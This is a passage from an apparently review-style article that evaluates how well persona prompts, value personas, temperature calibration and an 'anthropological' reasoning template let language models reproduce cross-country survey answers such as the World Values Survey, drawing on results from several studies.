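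A large gain doesn't mean a good match. India showed one of the larger improvements in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, but it did badly in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's, which measured how well the final answers fit. When an English prompt asked for the perspective of an Indian person, the models' answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and at 0.72 with those of Americans. The 0.20 was above the average of about 0.10 for the other countries' prompts, but a prompt that asked for an Arab perspective matched the Indian answers far more closely, at 0.57. The two studies also used different models and questions, which may add to the contrast.

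Their result for Egypt is odder. Answers to prompts that asked for an Arab perspective correlated at 0.48 with the Egyptian survey, but at 0.62 with the Turkish survey and 0.67 with the Iranian one, though neither Turkey nor Iran is an Arab country. The prompt seems to have produced a general picture of a religious and traditional society, which fits several countries about equally well. Such a picture might give the right answer about God for the man from Fayoum but be no help with the question about revolution.

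The results by topic support this reading. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science and 0.111 on work and economic fairness. Qwen gained 0.187 on religion and science and 0.090 on gender and social inclusion, but got slightly worse on democracy and government (−0.014) and on trust and institutions (−0.022). Wedgwood and colleagues also scored the direction of the answers, and religiosity was the easiest theme for all four models. The clearest failure was on institutional trust, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust institutions compared with the world average and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

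Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared how much answers vary between countries, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean). For the importance of religion, it was 0.41 among models with an English country prompt, close to the 0.37 among humans. For whether abortion is justifiable, it was 0.45 among humans and only 0.18 among models, and for homosexuality it was 0.59 and 0.29, so naming the country changed the models' answers far too little on these two questions. On the importance of politics in people's lives, the models tended to rank countries in the opposite order to the real one, and naming the country in English made this worse.

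Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models can retrieve a rough outline of a country's values but lack finer knowledge of its institutions. This seems plausible because many texts describe Jordan as religious, while the share of Jordanians who trust the courts appears mainly in survey reports and changes with events. If models do lack this knowledge, rewording the line will not supply it, and adding survey results to the prompt should help most on these topics.

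Retraining on local text doesn't reliably help either. Wedgwood and colleagues tried three smaller models built for Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and none predicted answers from its own region better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The Arabic model, Jais-2-8B-Chat, moved away from the human answers by 0.022, which may be due as much to its size as to its training.

### Wording the baseline

The comparison needs a baseline prompt that names no country but still asks for a human answer. Otherwise, the country prompt may do better only because it gets the model to answer as a human. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that without this instruction, models switch between answering as a person and as a program. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", on the grounds that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. They excluded prompts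 that didn't ask for a human answer from their analysis of values.

A study of average or typical answers should use a one-line baseline that names the country and asks for a prediction, because a weak baseline makes later methods look better than they are. Changing from role-play to prediction improved GPT-5.4's result by 0.042. If a researcher compared a long prompt that asks for a prediction with a single line that asks for role-play, this 0.042 would look like a benefit of the extra text. A long role-play prompt likewise needs a role-play baseline, so that the two differ only in length and content. Running both lines adds little to the cost and is a useful check because the effect varies by model. The choice made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example. "I am from Egypt" is a poor baseline because it doesn't ask the model to answer as an Egyptian.

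A suitable line would be: "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer this question? Choose the option closest to that person's answer." The second sentence avoids the confusing reference to the model's own view. The line should name the country outright, because Rajesh found personal names less reliable as a hint, and "Arab" is too broad if the human answers come from Egypt. Whether the line calls the person "average" or "typical" seems to matter less. Tao and colleagues saw no systematic pattern across their ten versions, although averaging over several is still sensible.

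The baseline prompt can be in English if the longer prompts are too. In tests by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, answers to the English country prompt tracked differences between countries better than answers to the same prompt in the local language, with an average correlation of 0.44 against 0.38 on the WVS questions. Keeping the language and answer format the same as the prompt gets longer matters more than which language is used.

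The scores should cover only questions that the model answered under both prompts, because naming a country changes how often models answer. In the same study, the share of valid replies rose from 89.7 percent with no perspective to 96.6 percent with the English country prompt. The results without a country should also appear next to the others for each country separately, because for Finland, the prompt that didn't name a country did better than the ones that did.

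## Describing the respondent in more detail

A one-line prompt gives the model the same text for every Egyptian, so the simulated Egyptians can disagree only through randomness in the model's output, and models mostly repeat one answer. With personas, the prompt describes the man from Fayoum differently from a student in Cairo, and those details can lead the model to different answers.

### From a survey file to a simulated population

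A researcher first draws respondents from the survey file and turns each one's attributes into a few sentences. The model then answers every question once per persona, and the researcher pools the answers. If $p_k^{(i)}$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$ under persona $i$, and $w_i$ is that respondent's survey weight, the simulated share for option $k$ is

$$m_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_k^{(i)}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

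For a model that returns only text, the probability is 1 for the option it picked and 0 for the others. The weights correct for a sample that doesn't match the population. If women are 60 percent of the sample but half the country, each woman counts as 50/60, or 0.83, and each man as 50/40, or 1.25. Drawing respondents in proportion to their weights makes the same correction, so a researcher should do only one of the two.

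The spread of the pooled answers has two sources. If $\mu_i$ is the model's mean answer under persona $i$, then (leaving out the weights)

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \text{mean}_i\,\mathrm{Var}(r \mid i) + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_i).$$

The first term is the variation within each persona's answers, and the second is the variation between personas. A one-line prompt has only one "persona", so its second term is zero. Using several personas can raise the second term, but only to the extent that their descriptions predict opinion.

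In the earlier question, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose options 1 to 4, so the variance of their answers is 1.0. Imagine that a description splits the population into two equal halves that average 1.7 and 2.3, a sizeable difference for a demographic attribute. A model that predicted both averages exactly, but gave everyone in the same half the same answer, would produce a variance of 0.09. The other 91 percent of the variance is between people with the same description. A description of what people believe could separate them much better than their age or sex.

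### Demographic facts or beliefs

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, a workshop submission by Axel Abels and three colleagues, compares both kinds of description. It tests 12 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families on 35 WVS questions. Nine of the ten countries lie on the outer edge of the cultural map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. The tenth, the United Kingdom, represents the countries that models already match fairly well.

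There were four conditions, each with its own prompt. The generic prompt asked for the answer of a typical human, and the country prompt added the country. The other two prompts named the country and described a respondent, one with demographic facts and the other with a value persona.

Each value persona is based on a respondent's answers to the ten items behind the cultural map. A language model writes one sentence, beginning with "You", for every possible answer to each item, and the persona consists of the sentences that match the respondent's answers. Someone who gives God great importance might get "You give God a large place in your life, whatever your politics" (an invented example). The second half of that sentence is meant to stop the model given the persona from inferring too much. Abels and colleagues told the writing model, for instance, that opposing homosexuality should not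 imply conservative views in general. Errors were significantly larger without such hedges. It made no significant difference whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences.

The error was the absolute difference between the simulated and real country averages, divided by the length of the scale. Value personas had the smallest error for most combinations of model and country. The other prompts did fairly well for the United Kingdom but much worse for countries such as Ghana, where value personas improved results the most. Value personas thus narrowed the gap between well-matched and poorly matched countries that remained with the country prompt.

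Demographic personas did worse than value personas, and most of the benefit they did have may come from naming the country. When Abels and colleagues left out nationality, the error changed a lot for demographic personas but only a little for value personas, which makes sense because a married 46-year-old with a degree could live in any country. Both kinds of persona tended to work better in larger models, but model size had no clear effect on how well the generic and country prompts worked.

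The instruction around the persona mattered less. In a separate test of the country prompt, results differed only modestly across about 13 wordings. The best wording told the model it was taking part in a social science simulation and should adopt the person's values as its own. A wording that asked for a prediction did not score best, although prediction had beaten role-play for three of Wedgwood and colleagues' four models. The scoring method may explain the difference. Abels and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities for all the options, so a preference for typical answers helped less.

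The main drawback is the number of requests. With 100 personas, 35 questions take 3,500 requests per country instead of 35. But the error fell quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off. If the personas' errors are independent, averaging four personas removes three quarters of the random error variance, and going from four to eight removes only another eighth of the original. Averaging does not remove errors that all the personas share. A user who wants only the country average can therefore use a few personas, but one who wants the spread of opinion needs enough personas to represent it.

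### Value personas already contain survey answers

A Ghanaian value persona adds ten real survey answers from Ghana to the prompt, while a demographic persona adds none, so comparing the two partly measures the effect of including survey data. The 35 test questions exclude those ten items, but about ten of the test questions are closely related to them. Answers about the importance of God are quite informative about the importance of religion, attendance at services, whether people call themselves religious, and confidence in churches. Similarly, views on abortion and homosexuality are closely related to views on divorce and suicide, signing petitions is related to joining boycotts and demonstrations, and happiness is related to health and life satisfaction.

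These neighbours can't be the whole explanation, because they make up only 29 percent of the questions and value personas beat the country prompt in most model-question pairs. Abels and colleagues also gave the models respondents' survey answers directly, as few-shot examples, but the written descriptions did substantially better. Since both forms contain survey answers, the wording seems to help the model use them. In the terms used earlier, a value persona both supplies information and works as a cue.

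The comparison lacks an ordinary statistical model, fitted on other countries, that predicts the 35 answers from the same ten answers. If such a model did as well, there would be little reason to pay for thousands of language-model requests. Abels and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miranda and Balbi in which prompts with value positions beat random forests, a standard statistical method, at predicting aggregate opinion. But that study covered only the United States, where a language model can add the most knowledge of its own.

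The ten items don't help equally in every country. To measure each item's contribution, Abels and colleagues used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an item over the different combinations of the others. The index of political priorities reduced the error for Japan and Sweden but increased it for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Each of the ten items reduced the error on average, and the full set reduced it in every country.

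Value personas are useful for asking a new question in a country that already has a survey. They can't be used directly in a country without one, and even a surveyed country can lack data on some items. Egypt lacks some, so the persona for the man from Fayoum would be incomplete.

### Widening the spread without moving the average

Even with value personas, the models' answers varied much less than people's did, though more than under the country prompt. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature $T$, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities:

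$$\tilde p_k \propto p_k^{1/T}.$$

Raising the temperature also pulls the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives options 1 to 4 probabilities of 2, 90, 7 and 1 percent, for an average of 2.07. At a temperature of 3, the simulated country's answers become more divided and their average rises to 2.31.

Abels and colleagues prevent this with a second factor, which tilts the probabilities back:

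$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\exp(\beta r_k).$$

Here $r_k$ is the option's number, and a computer search finds the $\beta$ that restores the original average. In the example, $\beta$ is about −0.35 and the shares become 22, 55, 17 and 6 percent. The average is again 2.07, but the variance rises from 0.13 to 0.63.

The temperature for each question was fitted to human answers on all the other questions. This calibration brought the spread of the simulated answers much closer to the human one, while the error in the averages stayed the same by construction. Lowering the temperature made the averages worse for every kind of prompt, which is an argument against always taking the model's most likely answer.

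The calibration also needs survey data. It sets the temperature from the other questions, so a topic on which nearly everyone agrees gets much the same temperature as a controversial one. It also adds variation to the answers without showing who holds which view, so a company that wants to know whether older or younger Ghanaians would dislike a product still depends on the personas.

### One attribute after another

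If a demographic description helps, a fuller one should presumably help more. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method, but its baselines are untrained models with persona prompts, so they can be used to test this. Each prompt names one of 14 countries and gives one to four attributes from gender, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status. The human answers come from the International Social Survey Programme, another cross-national survey, except those for Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which come from the WVS. The score is 100 times one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, so a score of 81 means a distance of 0.19.

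| Model | One attribute | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.25 | 81.29 | 80.99 | 80.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.33 | 78.70 | 78.91 | 79.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.35 | 81.12 | 80.87 | 80.57 |

Adding three more attributes changed each model's average score by less than one point, raising it in one model and lowering it in two. Some countries' scores changed more. With Qwen, Egypt's score rose from 67.63 to 72.09, while that of the United States hardly changed. With the larger Llama, the United States fell from 84.24 to 82.26 and Egypt rose by about one point.

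The small declines may come from noise in the human reference data rather than from worse model performance. The reference group appears to shrink as the persona gains attributes, for example from all Egyptian women to unmarried rural women without a degree. Four attributes with two values each make 16 groups, so Egypt's 1,200 respondents would average 75 per group. Percentages from 75 people are noisy, and that noise lowers the score of even a perfect model. The table also has no column for a prompt with the country alone, so it doesn't show whether the first attribute helped. It also doesn't show whether pooling the groups would give a better picture of the whole country.

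The models did react to the attributes. Luo and colleagues changed one detail at a time in otherwise identical prompts about Americans. Changing the person's education shifted the small Llama's answers by 0.094 on average, compared with 0.016 for a meaningless respondent label and 0.012 for the first letter of a name. But shifts that were often the wrong size or in the wrong direction would leave the score about the same. Training on survey data, by comparison, raised the same model's score to between 85.4 and 85.9, whatever the number of attributes.

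In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups within Singapore, using 2,012 respondents and 214 questions from the WVS. They defined 98 groups of at least 30 people by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They prompted the model for the answer of a typical Singaporean who was, for example, Chinese and Buddhist, and gave it a point if it chose that group's most common answer.

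On 48 groups defined by two attributes, GPT-4.1 was right 57.4 percent of the time and GPT-4o 56.5 percent. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged 45.0 percent. These figures are hard to interpret without results from a prompt that names only Singapore, because many groups share the same most common answer, and on 49 of the 214 questions all of them do. A model could therefore score well by giving the most common answer in Singapore whatever the persona. The groups differed most on religion and least on trust, so a persona can improve accuracy far more on religious questions.

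Accuracy also depended on whom the persona described. The open models averaged 38.1 percent for Malays aged 35 to 44 and 48.9 percent for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24. They also imitated men better than women, and Christians better than other religious groups. A simulated population built from these personas would be least reliable for the minorities that a user might most want to distinguish from the average.

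Training on survey answers raised the open models' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, and one of them, the 8-billion-parameter Sailor2-8B, overtook GPT-4.1 with 72.0 percent. The training data contained the same questions with answers from overlapping groups, such as Buddhists and Chinese women, so the models could learn how Singaporeans in general answer. Still, the result suggests that models without this training lack information about Singapore that a list of attributes doesn't supply.

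### How to word a description

A prompt can present the same attributes in several ways. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) combined each of three forms of address from earlier research with three ways of signalling race and gender. They told the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asked it to think of such a woman, or presented the details as questions and answers in an interview. They stated the attributes in ordinary words, listed them by category, or only hinted at them with a name such as Ms. Hernandez.

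The survey part of the experiment used 100 questions from American opinion polls and eight groups, defined by gender and by whether people were White, Black, Asian or Hispanic. With OLMo-2-7B, the best of the five models, the average distance from a group's real answers was 0.12 in the interview format and 0.14 in the other two formats. This improvement disappeared when the prompts conveyed demographics through names. Random answers had a distance of 0.25, so the interview format removed a modest part of the distance that remained with the other two formats.

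Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had worse distance scores than random answers. In 88 percent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on one option. It was good at identifying the majority opinion, so its poor distance score doesn't mean that it had less knowledge of American groups than OLMo.

The format had a larger effect when the models wrote freely. When an English prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a person explicitly identified as Hispanic and write a self-description, the model produced text in another language 98.8 percent of the time. It never did so in the interview format. Interviews and names also reduced stereotyped vocabulary. But names are hard to use across countries because a model may associate them with different people than the researcher intended. Lutz and colleagues found that a model sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans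 as those of people living in France.

A longer description isn't necessarily better, either. In Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, a paragraph about a country's average values barely changed the models' default answers. A panel of four personas based on WVS data worked better. Three described younger, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth summarised the whole country. The system combined their answers with further corrections and brought six of seven models between 10 and 24 percent closer to the human preferences. The seventh and smallest model improved by 3 percent.

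Dao-Sy and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the panel together with a running average of the system's earlier decisions for the same country, so the personas don't account for all of it. The human data were also choices that people in 20 countries had made about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, rather than answers to a values survey. The system's answers were closer to international opinion surveys than the unprompted model's, but that doesn't show that the system beats a line naming the country. The system also needs the model's score for each option, which services that return only text don't provide.

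### Groups that a description makes worse

Demographic prompts have uneven effects. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested 17 models on seven sets of texts that people had rated for qualities such as toxicity or sentiment. Adding a rater's profile to the prompt changed up to 80 percent of a model's answers but raised accuracy by at most 8 percentage points. The effect varied widely with the model and wording. For five of the seven sets, they borrowed the profiles from raters of other texts, so part of the gain can't have come from information about the actual raters.

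These were early models, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 newer ones, and its results explain why the average effect can be so small. The study had models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, and compared their ratings with those of the group named in the prompt. Profiles gave one or two attributes out of gender, age, race and education. People disagree about how to rate the same tweet or email, but these ratings don't measure values directly. The study still uses the same kind of distance as the survey studies, and it scores each group separately.

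Adding a profile of the annotator to the prompt helped 10 of 11 base models, which have learned only to continue text. Among the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect on these 12 was close to zero because gains for some groups cancelled out losses for others. The models' answers matched those of White annotators, men and people with a college degree more closely. When the prompt said the annotator was Black, the match with Black annotators fell by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.074 for offensiveness. For Black women, the match on offensiveness fell by 0.087. Larger models didn't respond better to the profiles.

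Occhipinti and colleagues then compared each profile's effect on the models' ratings with the group's actual difference from the average. Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than average, but the profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but their profile raised the models' ratings.

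Some of the gains also had little to do with the groups. Without a profile, the models rated texts much less polite than people did (0.38 compared with 0.58). Most profiles raised the ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings in general, but only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction the group differed from the average, so a persona from the wrong group might have improved the score too.

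The same could happen with a country's survey answers. If describing an Egyptian as rural makes a model give more religious answers to every question, its answers may match Egypt's more closely even if rural and urban Egyptians hardly differ on most of those questions. A researcher can check this by changing only the place of residence and comparing the shift in the model's answers with the difference between rural and urban respondents in the survey.

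## Asking the model to reason like an ethnographer

Given a demographic description, the model still has to work out what follows from being 46, educated and lower middle class in Fayoum. Anthropological prompting, a template that AlKhamissi and colleagues published in 2024, offers some guidance. It puts seven general remarks about culture before the persona and requires a paragraph of reasoning before the answer. The template improved GPT-3.5's match with Egyptian respondents, but it lowered the accuracy of all three models tested in a later study of five other countries.

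### Fieldwork without the field notes

The idea comes from ethnographic fieldwork, the main research method of cultural anthropology. Ethnographers spend a long time among the people they study, get to know them, and interpret what they say in light of everything else they have learned there. AlKhamissi and colleagues, one of whom is an anthropologist, wanted the model to think as if it had taken part in this fieldwork.

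The text that the model receives, however, never mentions fieldwork. It lists seven considerations in fewer than 200 words, and none of them is about a particular country. The template provides only headings for the kind of notes an ethnographer would bring back from Fayoum about how people there live and what they argue about. The right-hand column below illustrates how each heading applies to the man from Fayoum and the question of whether his society needs revolution, gradual reform or defence. That column is not part of the template.

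| Consideration | Content of the template | Possible meaning for this man |
|---|---|---|
| Emic and etic perspectives | Insiders and outsiders think about a question in different ways. | "Revolutionary action" may suggest different things to him and to a foreign observer. |
| Cultural context | Origin, language, home and kinship networks matter. | He lives in Fayoum, probably speaks Arabic, and may have relatives who depend on him. |
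| Personal values and experience | Both strongly affect how people understand daily life. | He was an adult when the revolution of 2011 removed Egypt's president. |
| Socioeconomic background | Income, family wealth and class affect answers. | A lower-middle-class household may want change and still fear disorder. |
| Cultural relativism | No culture is better than another. | Defending the present order is as legitimate an answer as reform. |
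| Space and time | Age and place matter. | He is 46 and lives outside the capital. |
| Nuance | People respond to the exact phrasing of a question. | "Gradually" may make reform sound safer. |

The template then gives the persona and instructs the model to answer from this perspective and convince later readers that such a person chose the answer. The plain persona prompt also includes both parts, but it ends by forbidding any commentary, while the template ends by asking for one coherent paragraph of reasoning based on the framework, followed by the number of one option on a new line.

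For the man from Fayoum, a model might write that he has a family and a modest position to protect, that he remembers the upheaval of 2011, and that rising prices still give him reason to want change. It would then choose gradual reform. But the same seven headings could just as easily lead to another answer. Perhaps 2011 convinced him that the state must be defended no matter what, or his degree never brought him the career he expected and he would welcome a second revolution.

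His values and experience would settle the matter, but the persona contains neither. It also leaves out his income, his family's wealth and his relatives, so the model has to invent several facts that the template directs it to consider. A value persona would supply some of them, but none of the published tests combines one with the template.

The last consideration, attention to phrasing, could even do harm, because ChatGPT wrote the questions and the model would be responding to words that no Egyptian respondent heard. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the framing still needs fine-tuning and that the template is needed in more versions and languages.

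### The test on Egyptian respondents

The original experiment used GPT-3.5 and English prompts, with 303 Egyptian personas and 30 questions in one wording each. The soft score rose from 0.4834 with the plain persona prompt to 0.5102 with the template, and the hard score from 0.2443 to 0.2838. Together, the two scores show what kind of improvement this was. An exact match adds a full point to both, so the average partial credit for a wrong answer is

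$$\frac{S-H}{1-H}.$$

GPT-3.5's wrong answers were no closer to the truth than before (0.316 for both prompts), so the whole gain comes from about four more exact matches per hundred answers. This counts in the template's favour, since the soft score is unlikely to have risen merely because answers drifted towards the middle of the scale.

The gain is small compared with the gap that remained. Across all four wordings of the questions, GPT-3.5 with the plain persona prompt had a soft score of 0.6595 against the American respondents. The template closed about 15 percent of the gap between that score and the Egyptian one. It brought the hard score to roughly the level that AceGPT and mT0-XXL, two models with 13 billion parameters, had reached with the plain prompt in English (both about 0.288). Asking GPT-3.5 in Arabic without the template gave almost the same result as using the template in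 English, with a soft score of 0.5015 and a hard score of 0.2856.

The wording of the questions also mattered. The plain prompt's soft score averaged 0.4708 across the four wordings, but was 0.4834 with the single wording used in this experiment. That difference is almost half the gain from the template, so a test with all four wordings would have been more convincing.

Both prompts contained the full demographic description, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the template is than a single line naming Egypt. It also didn't test reasoning alone. Reasoning alone may not explain the gain, since *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that reasoning did not consistently bring two Qwen 3 models closer to survey results, but GPT-3.5 could well have behaved differently.

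AlKhamissi and colleagues also didn't report the template's effect on the American personas. If it had improved those scores too, that would suggest GPT-3.5 was making better use of the descriptions. If it had made them worse, the template might only have moved the model away from American answers, whoever the persona was.

A majority vote over several responses helps only where the model's usual answer is right. On a two-option question, a vote over five responses raises accuracy to 84 percent if the model picks the right option 70 percent of the time, but lowers it to 16 percent if the model picks the right option 30 percent of the time. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the five-response vote, which only the plain prompt had, as an apparent advantage. But GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt was wrong on three quarters of the scored answers, so the vote may well have lowered its score. Giving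 both prompts the same number of responses would remove this doubt.

With plain prompts, the models in the study matched respondents from higher classes and with more education better. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the template improved GPT-3.5's match with the groups at the bottom and made its scores more even across social groups. However, only 25 of the 303 personas belonged to the lower class, and only seven had a low level of education. Those seven provide at most 210 answers, so a few unusual respondents could change the result for the whole group. The finding is therefore encouraging for class but is very weak evidence about education. The shortage of less educated personas probably comes from the matching in pairs, since few Americans have as little schooling as the least educated Egyptians.

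The survey format may also be a poor test of reasoning about a particular person's life. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmarks that treat culture as static facts or uniform values. Three of its four authors had also written the paper with the template.

### A second test in five countries

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) compared the template with their own method, which trains small models on role-played conversations. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with 44 WVS questions on social values, norms and stereotypes. The respondents came from the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan.

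Their persona prompt was more detailed than the Egyptian one. Besides sex, age, region, education, class and marital status, it gave the type of settlement, household size, profession, employment and whether the person was born in the country. A third condition, which Liu and colleagues call "cultural", followed Tao and colleagues in naming the culture without any demographics.

| Model | Prompt | Individual accuracy | KL divergence |
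|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Persona | 0.3162 | 0.6011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Culture only | 0.3274 | 0.6020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Anthropological | 0.3039 | 0.5694 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Persona | 0.4412 | 0.4817 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Culture only | 0.3921 | 0.5364 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Anthropological | 0.3420 | 0.5561 |
| Mistral 7B | Persona | 0.3273 | 0.6081 |
| Mistral 7B | Culture only | 0.3101 | 0.6227 |
| Mistral 7B | Anthropological | 0.2255 | 0.6604 |

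The template lowered individual accuracy in all three models, by about ten percentage points in Qwen and Mistral and by one in Llama. It improved the distribution, meaning it lowered divergence, only for Llama. The much simpler culture-only prompt also beat the template in five of the six comparisons.

For Llama, the two scores moved in opposite directions. This can happen if reasoning makes the answers more varied without making the model better at identifying who holds which view. Liu and colleagues reported both scores to detect such cases.

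The fall in Llama's accuracy is too small to mean much. Because the template was so slow, it ran on only 50 personas, apparently per country. The figures for the persona prompt are the same as in the main experiment, which used 1,000 personas per country. Fifty personas in each of five countries give 11,000 answers. Even if these were all independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points, compared with a fall of 1.2. The losses for Qwen and Mistral are far too large to be due to chance.

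The smaller sample also puts the template at a slight disadvantage on the KL divergence. When a researcher estimates the model's percentages from $n$ answers to a question with $K$ options, random error raises the expected divergence by up to about

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}.$$

With 50 answers, this is 0.01 for two options and 0.03 for four, while with 1,000 answers it is close to zero. Correcting for it would make Llama's improvement of 0.032 somewhat larger. It would probably not reverse the results for Qwen and Mistral, whose divergence rose by 0.074 and 0.052. (If the human percentages also came from only the 50 respondents, the distortion could be about twice as large.)

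### Slow answers and unreadable ones

Liu and colleagues allowed six hours per country for the template, on a single graphics card with the model compressed to four bits per parameter. The other prompts took three to four hours per country, and the template covered only a twentieth as many people. If that three to four hours covered all 1,000 personas, each one took 11 to 14 seconds, while the template took more than seven minutes per persona, or 30 to 40 times as long.

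Most of the extra time goes into writing the paragraphs. If each paragraph were 100 words, the model in the Egyptian experiment would write about 900,000 words to give 9,090 numbers. A commercial service that charges by the amount of text would bill for all of it.

Long answers also give a model more chances to refuse, fail to choose an option, or mention several numbers, which can lead a program to pick out the wrong one. Liu and colleagues put safety refusals in a separate category when they calculated the KL divergence, which amounts to treating them as wrong. They don't explain how they handled other answers that a program couldn't read, or how many of these each prompt produced.

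There are signs that this could matter. Nearly half of the WVS questions in this category, such as whether a child should learn thrift at home or whether the respondent would object to certain neighbours, have only two possible answers, so random guessing should be right more than a third of the time. Llama and Mistral scored slightly below that even with the plain persona prompt, and Mistral scored far below it with the template, at 22.6 percent. A model that knows little about a culture should do about as well as guessing, but not usually much worse. Systematic errors could lower its score further, for example if it always gave its own opinion on questions where most people disagree with it, but unreadable or refused answers seem at least as likely an explanation.

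A richer prompt can also lead to many more refusals. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Llama model refused 10 percent of direct questions with a basic cultural prompt and 30 percent with an advanced one. When the study used forced-choice dilemmas and measured the model's internal probabilities, the advanced prompt consistently did better than the basic one, especially for Vietnam and India. So a longer prompt can make a model's underlying preferences more accurate while making its written answers less usable. The advanced prompt may not have been AlKhamissi and colleagues' template, but any test of that template should report the share of readable answers alongside the score.

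### The template on other tasks

*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, by Binchi Zhang and four colleagues, used the template for tasks that have little to do with surveys. Every prompt described a married, upper-middle-class man of 50 with higher education, and only his nationality changed.

Ten of the tasks asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a text was, for instance, offensive or spam. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms in one number:

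$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of texts the model flagged correctly, $FP$ the number it flagged wrongly, and $FN$ the number it missed. The table gives the score multiplied by 100.

| Task | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic hate speech | 23.21 | 36.53 |
| Arabic offensive language | 38.72 | 76.15 |
| Bengali racism | 50.69 | 49.35 |
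| Bengali threats | 45.66 | 49.31 |
| Chinese gender bias | 16.67 | 0.00 |
| Chinese spam | 43.25 | 55.25 |
| Spanish negative stance | 50.68 | 49.68 |
| Spanish stereotypes | 46.09 | 55.52 |
| Turkish abusive language | 50.47 | 69.22 |
| Turkish spam | 37.80 | 45.62 |

The template improved seven of the ten scores. The gain on offensive Arabic is very large, but it is hard to attribute to cultural insight. The test set has 402 offensive texts among 2,000, so a program that flagged every text would score about 33 on the offensive ones. Without the template, the model scored 38.72, which isn't much better and suggests that it had trouble with the task itself. Almost any instruction that made it more selective might have helped.

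Zhang and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Without the template, it scored 76.88 on offensive Arabic, slightly more than the small model had scored with the template. Adding the template raised the large model's score to 81.75, a gain of about 5 points, compared with 37 for the small model. On the other three tasks, the template lowered the large model's score on Arabic hate speech from 53.34 to 52.58, raised it on Bengali racism from 35.28 to 36.38, and lowered it on Bengali threats from 30.74 to zero.

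A score of zero means the model correctly flagged none of the texts it should have caught. The small model also scored zero on Chinese gender bias, where the test set has 72 positive cases. A slightly worse understanding of Bengali or Chinese culture could hardly explain these scores. The model may have answered "no" every time, or answered in a form that the scoring program could not use.

The instructions conflict because the template calls for a paragraph of reasoning and then a number, while the task prompt allows only a 1 or a 0 and rules out explanations. If the models followed the task prompt, they received the seven considerations but did not write the reasoning. In that case, the gains on seven tasks came from the framework and the persona as cues, or simply from the longer prompt. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the persona alone, so their results can't separate these effects.

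The template did worse on cultural knowledge. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B whether proposed answers to CulturalBench questions about five countries were true or false. The questions cover matters such as food and etiquette. The F1 score fell from 36.07 to 25.00 for China, from 30.30 to 20.00 for Germany, from 58.33 to 45.00 for Spain and from 47.83 to 27.78 for Turkey. It rose slightly for South Korea, from 38.30 to 40.00. The sets are small, with 35 correct answers in the German one, but four falls of ten points or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

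One plausible reason is that these questions have right answers, while the template treats answers as products of someone's class, age and experience. A model that plays a well-off man of 50 may give his opinion about a dish or custom instead of the fact. The template's remark that culture is not objective won't help either. The mismatch in format may again have contributed, since the template asks for a number and the task asks for "true" or "false". Whatever the cause, a company that wants correct information about Turkish customs has no reason to include the template.

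### Why the two survey tests disagree

The classification and knowledge tasks measure something else, so the conflict is between the Egyptian test and the one by Liu and colleagues. One obvious difference is the models they used. GPT-3.5 was probably much larger than the three models Liu and colleagues tested, which also ran in compressed form, and small models may be worse at handling a long list of considerations. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the results varied so much among the three small models, with Llama losing about one point of accuracy and Mistral ten.

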